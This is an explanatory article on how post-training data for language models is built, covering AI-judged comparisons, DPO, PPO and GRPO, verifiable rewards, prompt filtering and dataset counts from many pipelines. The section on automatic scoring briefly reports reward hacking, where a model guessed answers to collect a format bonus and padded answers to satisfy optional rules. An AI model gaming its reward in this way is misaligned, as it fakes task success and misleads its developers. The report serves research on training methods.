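Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have a language model make them. They give it the prompt, two answers and a description of what to look for, and record its choice. Anthropic's constitutional AI method, from 2022, was an influential early example. People chose the more helpful answer in about 135,000 comparisons, and a model used a list of written principles to choose the less harmful answer in about 183,000.

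An AI judge can also score each answer. Lambert describes the UltraFeedback dataset, whose developers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. A related method is to generate many answers and have a judge or reward model pick the best one as the winner. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) calls this a common way to construct comparisons.

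For some prompts, developers don't need a judge to compare answers. On a maths problem with a known solution, any correct answer is preferred to any incorrect one. For precise instructions, Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer gets one poem by sending a model the full request and another by leaving out the rule about the letter. The dataset stores both poems under the full request, so the first is marked as preferred. The second may be the better poem, but that doesn't matter for teaching the model to follow instructions.

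AI judges cannot simply replace people. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI added public comparisons to a small starting dataset after checking them in different ways. The reward model's average score rose by 0.1 points when language models did the checking alone and by 2.3 points when people did it. Including similar comparisons that people had already judged in the language models' instructions raised the score by 0.9 points over language models alone.

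The company's full method uses people where they help most. Over eight rounds, annotators carefully checked a small set of pairs, and a program found which of these the current reward model got wrong. The program then searched the public data for similar pairs, and several language models judged these by majority vote, using the annotators' decisions as examples. The developers randomised the order of the two answers, since a judge may favour whichever comes first. These rounds produced about a million comparisons. Reward models and language models then sorted through tens of millions more without human help.

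The resulting 26 million comparisons therefore reflect human preferences only indirectly. Developers of the leading assistants don't publish the balance between human and AI judgements, so we don't know how far the same is true of their comparisons. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with both its full human comparison data and an account of how its developers collected it. Many teams avoid the expense of collecting human comparisons by using AI judges or an existing reward model.

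### Direct preference optimization

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University showed how to train an assistant on comparisons without a reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), begins with the quantity that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning maximises, the score minus β × ln(p_RL / p_SFT). For any given set of scores, a little algebra gives the model that does best on average:

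p_RL = p_SFT × e^(score / β) / Z

The best possible model starts from the SFT model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. Dividing by Z, which is the same for every answer to a prompt, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

score = β × ln(p_RL / p_SFT) + β × ln Z

An answer's score can therefore be read off from how much more probable it has become since supervised fine-tuning. DPO puts this expression into the reward model's loss in place of r. The loss contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the terms with Z cancel:

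loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p_w / p_w,SFT) − ln(p_l / p_l,SFT)])

At the start of training, the model is identical to the SFT model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer 20 times as probable as before and the other answer a twentieth as probable, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.44.

DPO trains on the same pairs as a reward model but combines the last two stages of Karpathy's table. It needs no separate prompt dataset, because each comparison already includes its prompt, and the assistant doesn't have to generate new answers during training. It is therefore much simpler than reinforcement learning and needs much less computation.

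With DPO, the assistant learns only from the answers in the dataset, whereas a reward model can score new ones. If the pairs came from other models, much of the training may go toward correcting mistakes that this assistant would never make. And because the loss depends only on how the preferred answer's log-probability changes relative to the other's, it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable. If that answer's probability halves while the other's drops to a hundredth of its starting value, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, and some of the lost probability may go to answers that nobody has judged.

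## Prompts for reinforcement learning

The prompt dataset needs no answers, since the model writes its own during training, and these change as it improves. In the last stage of *Rufus-Air*, for example, Amazon's developers used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons, but left out the two answers that came with each prompt and the label marking the better one. Amazon's model wrote new answers, and a reward model scored them.

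Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which include the mistakes it tends to make, and low scores make those mistakes less likely. A demonstration raises the probability of a good answer that somebody else wrote, but it doesn't show the model's own mistakes. However, reinforcement learning can use only the answers the model produces, so if the model never answers a prompt well, there is no good answer to reinforce.

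### One training step

In each step of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, the training program drew 512 customer prompts at random. The model answered each in at most about 1,000 tokens, and the reward model scored the answer. Another model, which started as a copy of the reward model, predicted the score. The program then made the answer's tokens more likely if the score was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower.

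The method is called proximal policy optimization (PPO). "Proximal" refers to a limit on each step. Once a token is about 20% more or less probable than when the model wrote the answer, moving its probability further in that direction brings no more benefit.

Ouyang and colleagues trained for 256,000 episodes, where an episode is one prompt with one rollout. That makes 500 steps. The program split each step's rollouts into eight groups and adjusted the parameters once per group, or about 4,000 times in all. Dividing the episodes by the 31,144 prompts gives

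256,000 / 31,144 ≈ 8.2 rollouts per prompt

Each prompt came up about once every 60 steps throughout the training run. Lambert (2026) says in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that this dataset had about 100,000 prompts, roughly three times the number given in OpenAI's paper.

Newer methods usually generate all of a prompt's rollouts together. Rufus-Air's reasoning stage uses batches of 256 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt. Its coding stage started with 128 prompts and 64 rollouts per prompt.

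### InstructGPT's objective

The training maximises

objective = average over rollouts of [score − β × ln(p_RL / p_SFT)] + γ × average over pretraining texts of ln(p_RL)

The score comes from the reward model. The labelers' demonstrations have an average score of 0, so a positive score means an answer scored above their average.

The term with β penalizes the model for differing from the SFT model. Suppose an answer has 40 tokens and the model in training gives each of them 1.3 times the probability that the SFT model gave it. The logarithm of the probability ratio for the whole answer is 40 × ln 1.3 ≈ 10.5. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so the penalty is about 0.21, and a score of 1.2 becomes 0.99. An answer that has become less probable gets a small bonus instead, but the penalty averaged over all the answers the model might write is never negative.

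The γ term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so maximising it keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI drew this text at random from GPT-3's training data, using eight passages for every rollout, or about two million in all. It set γ to 27.8. In experiments on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, values of 20 or more recovered the scores that reinforcement learning had lowered on standard tests. The extra text made little difference to which answers the labelers preferred.

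The drift penalty has since become optional. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero even when training against a reward model, though its runs lasted only 60 steps. Rufus-Air's reasoning stage also omits the penalty, probably because a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem is hard to exploit. Its search stage, in which a language model judges the answers, uses a small penalty with a coefficient of 0.001.

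### Where the prompts come from

InstructGPT trained on prompts from about 5,200 customers, who contributed six each on average. Half of the prompts had 62 tokens or fewer. The researchers looked for near-duplicates by checking for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text, as happens when a customer sends one template many times with different endings. They also never split a customer's prompts between the training and validation sets.

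Amazon's developers took most of Rufus-Air's prompts from public datasets, such as mathematics problems, science questions and programming contests. They also used 134 small programs that generate logic puzzles.

Language models wrote the prompts for the instruction-following stage. People wrote a list of single rules, and a model combined two to six of them into one request, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs of fewer than 40 words each, with "therefore" appearing once. This method produced 14,000 prompts. A model also played the user in long conversations, changing the requirements and adding distractions to make the assistant fail. Each conversation, up to and including the last user message, became a prompt, which gave another 13,000.

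The developers removed duplicate programming problems by comparing their text, ignoring capitalization and spacing. As with the demonstrations, they searched for overlap with the tests they planned to use. They also had to check that problems were solvable, since a wrong answer key or a broken test makes every rollout appear to fail. For the reasoning and coding prompts, they had a stronger model attempt each problem and dropped any it never solved. This removes many faulty problems, but also some sound ones that are too hard for the stronger model.

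Prompts also have to suit whatever scores the answers. Amazon tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a dataset with more varied tasks than HH-RLHF. But the reward model couldn't score the answers reliably, and the assistant got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

### From reward models to automatic checks

For many prompts, a program can score the answer without a reward model. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to Lambert, the name comes from Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular in 2025. The model still gets no answer to imitate, but each prompt now comes with something hidden from the model that the program uses for checking. Rufus-Air has examples of most kinds:

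| Task | What comes with the prompt | When the answer scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The final answer | The model's final answer is equivalent |
| Science question | A short reference answer | The text matches closely enough |
| Logic puzzle | A checking program | The program accepts the solution |
| Programming problem | Up to 50 tests | The code passes all of them |
| Precise instructions | A checking function for each rule | The answer satisfies every rule |
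| Office-style task with tools | A simulated service with a database | The database ends up in the right state |
| Software repair | A working copy of the project and its tests | The tests pass after the model's changes |

In the reasoning stage, 83.5% of the prompts ask for a final answer in a set format, and the stored answers have a median length of five tokens. These answers are far too short to show the model how to reason, so it has to find its own reasoning, and it gets full credit whenever that leads to the right answer.

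The last two rows of the table involve whole software environments. For example, one simulated music service has a database and a tool for creating playlists, and the prompt is a request for a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. The model calls tools, reads the results and tries again if something fails. When it stops, a program checks whether the database contains the right playlist. The rollout is this whole sequence of actions, which may exceed 100,000 tokens in the search stage. Building such an environment takes much more work than writing the request.

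Automatic scoring can still reward the wrong behaviour. Amazon at first gave its search model a small bonus for putting a final answer in the required format, and the model learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. The developers removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive score. When they tried adding rules for desirable but optional content in the instruction-following stage, the model began writing long, repetitive answers that covered as many of the rules as possible.

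Yin and colleagues tested how much the choice of scorer matters. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the scorer. The maths prompts were competition problems and the chat prompts were open-ended requests. In the table, MATH500 and AIME are mathematics tests, and HumanEval is a programming test. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model acting as judge prefers the trained model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

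| Prompts and scorer | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, automatic check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Half maths and half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 |

A model trained only on chat prompts, without any answer keys, did about as well on MATH500 as one trained on maths problems with automatic checks. The model trained with automatic checks did clearly better only on AIME, the hardest of these tests. The reward model and the chat prompts were both important for open-ended conversation.

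The reward model came from Skywork AI's series, trained on tens of millions of comparisons, so training on these 5,000 prompts depended on a far larger dataset than the table suggests. The automatic check needed only 5,000 short answers. The AlpacaEval results may favour the reward model somewhat, since the judge is a language model and may rate responses similarly.

### Why some prompts teach nothing

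Many developers have replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no separate model to predict scores. It compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = score − average score of the group

Training makes the tokens of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and gets two of them right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has −0.25.

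| Right answers out of 8 | Average score | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Variance of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | | 0 |

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the scores don't change the model, even though generating the answers took computation. Scores have the highest variance on prompts that the model solves about half the time. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) cites a proof that choosing the prompts with the highest variance is equivalent to choosing those with the greatest expected improvement.

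According to *Reasoning Arena* (2026), groups in which every answer is wrong are very common early in training, when the model is weak, and groups in which every answer is right become more common as it improves. A prompt can therefore be useless at first, then useful, then useless again.

Eight answers are too few to measure difficulty accurately. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, then

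probability of no signal = p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all eight attempts is (1 − p)^8, which is under 1% for p = 0.5, 43% for p = 0.1 and 92% for p = 0.01. A developer who removes every problem with no right answer in eight attempts will throw out 43% of the problems that the model solves a tenth of the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) points out that many recent methods share this weakness because they infer a prompt's difficulty from a limited number of answers.

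The usual form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can magnify scoring errors. In Rufus-Air's search stage, each question has 16 rollouts, and a judge can give partial credit. If one answer scores higher than 15 identical others, division gives it an advantage of 3.75 whether it is ahead by a full point or by 0.1, so a small mistake by the judge counts as much as a solved question. The developers compared two runs that differed only in this step. Over the compared part of training, the share of validation questions solved rose from 55.8% to 64.8% without the division and from 49.7% to 58.7% with it.

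### Difficulty filtering in Rufus-Air

Amazon's developers had the model attempt the prompts before training and removed those it was unlikely to learn from. The "stronger model" in the table is a model from another company or team that they used to check whether a task was solvable.

| Stage | Removed as too easy | Removed as too hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Solved more than 80% of the time | Never solved by the model, or never by the stronger model |
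| Coding | Solved in all four attempts | Never solved by the stronger model |
| Instruction following | Solved in more than 80% of eight attempts | Never solved by the stronger model in four attempts |
| General tool use and coding agent | Solved reliably | Never solved |
| Search | Solved at least once in eight attempts without tools, or at least four times in eight with tools | Never solved in eight attempts with tools |

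For the search stage, the developers started with 36,614 questions and kept about 2,200, or 6%. The model could answer about a quarter of the original questions from memory, so training on them would have taught it to skip the search. When it attempted the remaining questions with tools, it never solved 15.5% of them and always solved 31.4%, so nearly half would have given no signal. The developers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in one to three of eight attempts.

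The reasoning stage also filters prompts during training. For each batch, the program takes 1,024 prompts, has the model answer each one 16 times, and keeps a prompt's answers only if their average score is above 0 and no higher than 0.8. A batch needs 256 prompts, so up to three quarters of the answers may go unused. The benefit is that the selection changes as the model improves, adding problems that were once too hard and dropping those that have become easy.

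Amazon's developers say the choice of prompts contributed more to the reasoning stage's gains than the details of the RL method. The stage raised the score on a test of difficult science questions from 68.2% to 73.5%, while scores on two years of a mathematics competition fell by less than three points, which is within the noise. However, these figures only compare the model before and after the stage, so they don't show how it would have done if trained on unfiltered prompts.

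There is less agreement about the hardest prompts. Rufus-Air's coding stage keeps problems that the model failed in all four attempts, in case it solves them later. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* uses a teacher model to guide the weaker model through problems it can't yet solve, which makes them useful for training. It also cites an experiment in which training on only the hardest problems worked much better than training on a random selection.

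### How many prompts are needed

For reasoning, experiments suggest that a small, well-chosen set of prompts can work as well as a much larger one. In *LIMR*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 8,523 competition-style maths problems, then trained it again from the same starting point on 1,389 problems selected from that set. The average score on three mathematics tests was 40.5% before training, 57.0% with the full set, 58.1% with the selected problems and 49.4% with 1,389 problems chosen at random.

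To select the problems, the researchers first trained on the full set and recorded how the model's score on each problem changed. They kept the problems whose scores rose along with the average. The method saves no training the first time, because it needs a complete run on all 8,523 problems. The selected problems' small lead over the full set could be due to chance, since two of the three tests had only 30 and 40 questions. The gap of nearly nine points between selected and random problems is more convincing.

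In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on only one prompt. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model that Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics.

| Training prompts | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
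| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Training on 7,500 problems gave an average of 36.7%, about the same as training on two.

One of the most effective prompts was an easy problem about wind pressure on a sail. The base model usually reached the last step, the cube root of 2,048, but then gave varying answers. The reference answer was 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Training on nearly any other problem the researchers tried also raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more, unless the model could hardly ever produce the reference answer.

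A model can train extensively on a single prompt. The program put 128 copies of the problem in every batch and generated eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 answers per step. Over nearly 2,000 steps, the model wrote about two million answers to one problem, almost eight times as many as InstructGPT generated for its 31,144 prompts.

The model was solving its training problem almost every time before step 100, yet it kept improving at other problems. The researchers had added a term to the objective that rewards varied output, so the model kept producing new attempts and occasional errors. When they removed the term, improvement largely stopped after about 150 steps, as expected from the example with eight rollouts, in which the model learns nothing from a solved prompt.

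### Whether these gains are new skills

The strongest objection to the one-prompt result comes from the same paper, which reports gains from two runs that could not have taught the model any mathematics. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained the model without scores, using only the training term that encourages varied output. Its MATH500 result rose 27 points to 63.4%, a gain about 70% as large as the one from the sail problem with its scores. In the second, they gave the sail problem an absurd stored answer, 929,725, and the model reached 64.4%.

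Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something simpler, and the researchers attribute a large part of it to format, because the base model often fails to give a final answer in the form that the test requires. They found that format also accounts for a large part of the improvement from training on the full set of 1,209 problems. The scores for one prompt and 1,209 prompts may be similar partly because both correct this failure. Format can't explain all of the improvement, though, because training with the correct answer to the sail problem added about ten points beyond what the runs without useful scores achieved.

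The result also depends on the model. The average score of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct over the six tests rose from 17.5% to only 19.0% with one prompt and 19.8% with 1,209. Qwen2.5-Math was pretrained on much more mathematics, which probably gave reinforcement learning more mathematical ability to build on.

Some of these gains come from better reasoning rather than better formatting. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the base model failed only 1.8% of MATH500 problems because of badly formatted answers. Reinforcement learning reduced its reasoning errors from 26.6% to about 20%.

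Researchers also test for new skills by giving a model several attempts and measuring pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing good answers more frequent, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for large k stays about the same. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found almost exactly this pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the average pass@1 on six tests from 37.9% to 51.0%, but raised pass@64 only from 75.4% to 76.0%. In the 14-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose by 17 points and pass@64 didn't change.

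Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, got a different result when they applied reinforcement learning at several points during the pretraining of their own one-billion-parameter model. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on school maths problems from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at this early point failed to improve. Applying it directly to the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but when they fine-tuned the model on demonstrations first, it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. They concluded that the demonstrations, rather than reinforcement learning, restrict what the model tries.

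That explanation doesn't fit the Qwen2.5 results well, because those models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But modern base models often see many questions and worked answers in pretraining, which may have a similar effect to demonstrations. Bansal and colleagues' model was small and much weaker, so it had more room to improve at pass@32.

The effects of reinforcement learning are easier to see in chess, because a program can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on records of human games, fine-tuned them, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model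 had almost never made, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. Models with more pretraining improved faster with the same amount of reinforcement learning.

These findings help explain the small prompt counts. A few prompts can be enough when the base model already has most of the skill and needs practice using it, but they probably wouldn't teach it a subject missing from pretraining.

### Variety of prompts

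Several studies from 2026 suggest that adding different kinds of prompts works better than adding more of the same kind, though not all of the evidence is strong. *Learning from Less* (2026) trained a model on counting problems with a limited amount of computing. Training was very unstable on 100 easy problems but stable on 100 problems of mixed difficulty. It took 500 easy problems to match the mixed set's results on easy questions, which is the basis for a claim that varied data is five times as efficient. With the same amount of computing, larger mixed sets did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because the model practiced each problem less.

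*Forge* (2026) compared training on ten types of optimisation task with training on three. On unrelated tests, the model trained on ten types averaged 53.6 and the model trained on three averaged 53.0, although the first had only about 30% as many examples of each type. Having fewer examples of each type therefore did no harm, but a difference of 0.6 is too small to establish that variety helped.

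*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) tried to get the benefits of varied prompts from a single one. Training on one well-chosen maths problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and an artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one tested.

Open-ended requests seem to need more prompts than mathematics or code. Yin and colleagues got most of the gains on checkable tasks with 1,000 prompts, while conversation kept improving as they added chat prompts. They increased the number of training steps along with the number of prompts, so some of that improvement may come from longer training. A larger set still makes sense for conversation, because users ask for letters, recipes, advice and jokes, and training on one may not help much with the others.

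Training on more questions with checkable answers doesn't improve conversation either. General-Reasoner, built on the same base model, was trained on 230,000 such questions and scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, while Yin and colleagues' model was trained on 5,000 questions from the same collection and scored 35.1. General-Reasoner did better on some hard tests, including difficult science questions (50.0% compared with 38.9%), although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

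### Loss of variety in the answers

When Karpathy preferred base models for inventing Pokémon names, the reason was that models trained with reinforcement learning "lose some entropy". Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs:

entropy = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + …)

If a model gives ten names a probability of 10% each, the entropy is 2.30. If it gives one name 91% and each of the others 1%, the entropy is 0.50. The second model can still produce all ten names, but someone who asks for several names will mostly get the same one.

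InstructGPT's objective encourages this narrowing. As in the derivation of DPO, the model that maximizes the objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score / β). With β = 0.02, if one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Such a small difference in score may reflect only an arbitrary preference in the reward model. Real training stops well before this optimum but moves toward it.

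Variety also falls when every right answer gets the same score. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* measured how varied the first calculation was across a model's solutions, using entropy. Reinforcement learning reduced this entropy from 1.06 to 0.74 for the smaller Qwen2.5 model and from 1.21 to 0.71 for the larger one. Among correct solutions to school maths problems, it fell much more steeply, from 0.89 to 0.29 for the smaller model and from 0.97 to 0.30 for the larger. A likely reason is that the most common correct method appears in the most rollouts, so training reinforces it most often and makes it even more common.

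*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's wording, logic and meaning become less varied during training, and used this narrowing to help detect whether a particular prompt was in the training data. Selecting a small set of prompts may make the narrowing worse. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), entropy was much lower in runs on selected prompts than in runs on the full set, which could leave the model with fewer new approaches to try later in training.

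Reinforcement learning does not always reduce the variety of a model's answers. In Rufus-Air's search stage, entropy rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while the model got better at answering new questions. Without the small drift penalty, entropy rose to 1.12, so the developers had to limit variety at this stage.

A narrow range of answers is a defect for some uses. A doctor, for example, may want a list of possible diagnoses rather than the same one repeated. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a medical question to which a model trained in the usual way gave only three different answers in 30 attempts. The researchers trained another version to give three answers at a time and scored them as a set. In ten attempts, which also made 30 answers, this version gave many more different diagnoses.

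## Dataset counts published for complete pipelines

Few developers have published how much data went into each stage of their pipelines, which we need to know to test the 2023 ranges. Companies often release a model's parameters publicly, but Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* that most disclose little or only part of the pretraining data and training recipe. The best-documented models come from universities, non-profit institutes and a few companies that mainly sell something else, such as chips.

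### Counts from fourteen pipelines

Llama 2 is Meta's 2023 successor to LLaMA. The Allen Institute documented a post-training recipe that starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 in Tülu 3. It documented whole pipelines in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. DeepSeek published counts for its general model V3 and reasoning model R1. SmolLM3 is a small model from Hugging Face, Nemotron 3 Super is a large model from the chip company NVIDIA, and Instella-MoE is from AMD, another chip company. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a Swiss university project in *Apertus 1.5*.

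The OLMo 2 figures below are for the smallest version of the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated that version's post-training on the institute's public data. Karpathy's nanochat is a small teaching pipeline that trains a model with 561 million parameters. The programmer Simon Willison listed its datasets when it came out in October 2025.

The table's units are examples for demonstrations, pairs for comparisons and prompts for RL data, unless a cell gives another unit. A dash marks a missing total.

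| Model | Date | Pretraining tokens | Demonstrations | Comparisons | RL prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with InstructGPT | 2020, 2022 | 0.3 trillion | 12,725 | 33,207 rankings | 31,144 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | – |
| Index SLM | June 2024 | 2.8 trillion | Under 100,000 | Over 100,000 | None |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | November 2024 | 15 trillion (Llama 3.1) | 939,344 | About 270,000 | About 30,000 |
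| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 1.5 million | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 14.8 trillion (V3) | 804,745 | 66,000 | About 150,000 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 2025 | 4 trillion | 861,812 | 371,767 | 29,689, then 7,499 |
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | 11.2 trillion | 1.8 billion tokens | About 447,000 | None |
| nanochat | October 2025 | About 11 billion | 21,400 | None | 7,473 (optional) |
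| Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion parameters | November 2025 | 5.9 trillion | 2.27 million | 150,000 | About 100,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | 25 trillion | 7 million | – | 1.2 million rollouts |
| Instella-MoE | September 2026 | 7.1 trillion | 2.9 million | 150,000 | 29,800 |
| Rufus-Air | 2026 | 23 trillion (for a larger sibling of its base model) | 9,014,929 | None of its own | About 260,000 |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | October 2026 | 15 trillion, then 4 trillion | 3,707,851 (text only) | 242,688, made during training | 349,300 |

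Comparing counts in different units can be misleading. Nemotron 3 Super's 1.2 million rollouts might come from 75,000 prompts if the model answered each one 16 times. The Apertus figure leaves out nearly 44 million image examples. Olmo 3 has a separate version for ordinary chat, with its own datasets. *GAW-PO* (2026) used about 209,000 of that version's comparisons and described them as 80% of the total, which implies a total of about 260,000.

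Open projects also reuse each other's data, so the rows are not independent. Instella-MoE took its 150,000 comparisons and most of its demonstrations from Olmo 3. Apertus 1.5 took its comparison prompts from Olmo 3's chat version. Several similar counts may therefore reflect one decision at the Allen Institute.

### Rufus-Air from start to finish

Amazon's developers began with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai that has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. They did no pretraining themselves and took all nine million demonstrations from 17 public datasets.

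*Rufus-Air* breaks the demonstrations down by type. The last column divides the training tokens by the number of examples.

| Type | Examples | Training tokens | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tool use | 3,568,388 | 3.84 billion | 1,080 |
| General chat | 1,599,070 | 3.30 billion | 2,060 |
| Science and technology | 1,359,334 | 2.37 billion | 1,740 |
| Mathematics | 1,146,108 | 7.96 billion | 6,950 |
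| Code | 792,807 | 4.25 billion | 5,360 |
| Coding with tools | 549,222 | 5.32 billion | 9,690 |

Tool use, which was rare in assistants in 2022, makes up 46% of the examples. The other examples total nearly five million, and the general chat examples alone number 16 times the top of the 2023 range.

Seven stages of reinforcement learning follow. Amazon's developers ordered them mainly from the hardest reward for the model to exploit to the easiest, so that it would spend little time training on unreliable rewards. Automatic checks on mathematics and code come first, and a reward model comes last. Instruction following comes early, even though a language model judges part of it, because the developers thought the model would have little opportunity to exploit that judge.

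For each stage, the table gives the number of prompts the developers collected and the number the model had trained on by the checkpoint they kept. The second number is calculated from the batch size and the number of steps, so a prompt used twice counts twice.

| Stage | Prompts collected | Prompts trained on | What scores the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 121,161 | – | Stored answers and checking programs |
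| Coding | 29,405 | About 3,600 | Software tests |
| Instruction following | About 27,000 | About 23,000 | Checking programs and a language model |
| General tool use | About 2,000 | About 3,300 | Final state of a simulated service |
| Coding with tools | About 4,000 | – | Software tests |
| Search | About 2,200 | About 1,300 | A language model |
| Open-ended answers | 75,815 | About 22,000 | A reward model |

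The total is about 260,000 prompts. The reasoning figure may be too high, because the developers give it before describing their difficulty filters and don't say how many prompts remained after filtering.

The model actually trained on far fewer prompts. In the coding stage, the developers kept the version from step 33, which had trained on at most 12% of the problems. Across the five stages where this can be calculated, the model trained on at most about 52,000 different prompts out of 136,000. A large pool lets developers train for longer without repeating prompts, but its size is a poor measure of how much reinforcement learning took place.

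### What replaced human comparisons in Rufus-Air

For the last stage, Amazon's developers used an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters from Skywork AI's V2 series. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a set of 112,052 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowd workers. Training on all the prompts made the model worse at coding and following instructions, so the developers removed prompts whose stored answers were missing, empty or otherwise broken, leaving 75,815 prompts.

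This stage raised the model's win rate from 83% to 89% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests with answers judged by a language model. On its creative writing requests, the win rate rose from 39% to 53%, while Z.ai's own assistant, built on the same base model, reached 60%. The developers had not tried a reward model tuned for style.

Rufus-Air therefore needed no new comparisons, but the Skywork reward models it used were trained on 26 million pairs. People had checked only a small part of these directly. Amazon's comparison count could reasonably be given as zero or 26 million, depending on whether a borrowed model's training data belongs to the pipeline. The same problem affects the demonstrations, many of which come from models that had already been post-trained.

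### How the 2023 ranges have held up

"Trillions of words" was too high for GPT-3 but fits every later model in the table except nanochat. At three quarters of a word per token, those models' training sets range from about 1.5 trillion words for Llama 2 to about 19 trillion for Nemotron 3 Super. "Web text" is now a less accurate description than the word count, because much of the data for recent models is code and machine-written text.

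The range of 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations is far too low for most current pipelines. From Tülu 3 onwards, every model in the table with a count in examples, except nanochat, has more than 800,000. These counts are eight to 90 times the top of the range.

For Llama 2, Meta's researchers first tried millions of public examples, then got better results from a much smaller set written by their own contractors. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, partly because the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the contractors', and had the contractors make comparisons instead. People stopped writing most demonstrations once models could write acceptable answers, because developers could then produce many more without hiring more writers.

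For comparisons, the 2023 range of 100,000 to 1 million still fits. Tülu 3, OLMo 2, SmolLM3, Olmo 3, Instella-MoE and Apertus 1.5 all have between 150,000 and 450,000 pairs. Llama 2 is above the range, with 1.4 million pairs from Meta's contractors and 2.9 million including public data. DeepSeek-R1 is below it, with 66,000.

People no longer make most of the judgements in these datasets. DeepSeek used its V3 model to judge R1's pairs, and Tülu 3 used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The pairs that Instella-MoE took from Olmo 3 had no judge. In each pair, the preferred answer comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. This method, called delta learning, is based on the assumptions that the larger model's answer is usually better and that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more for training than how good the preferred answer is.

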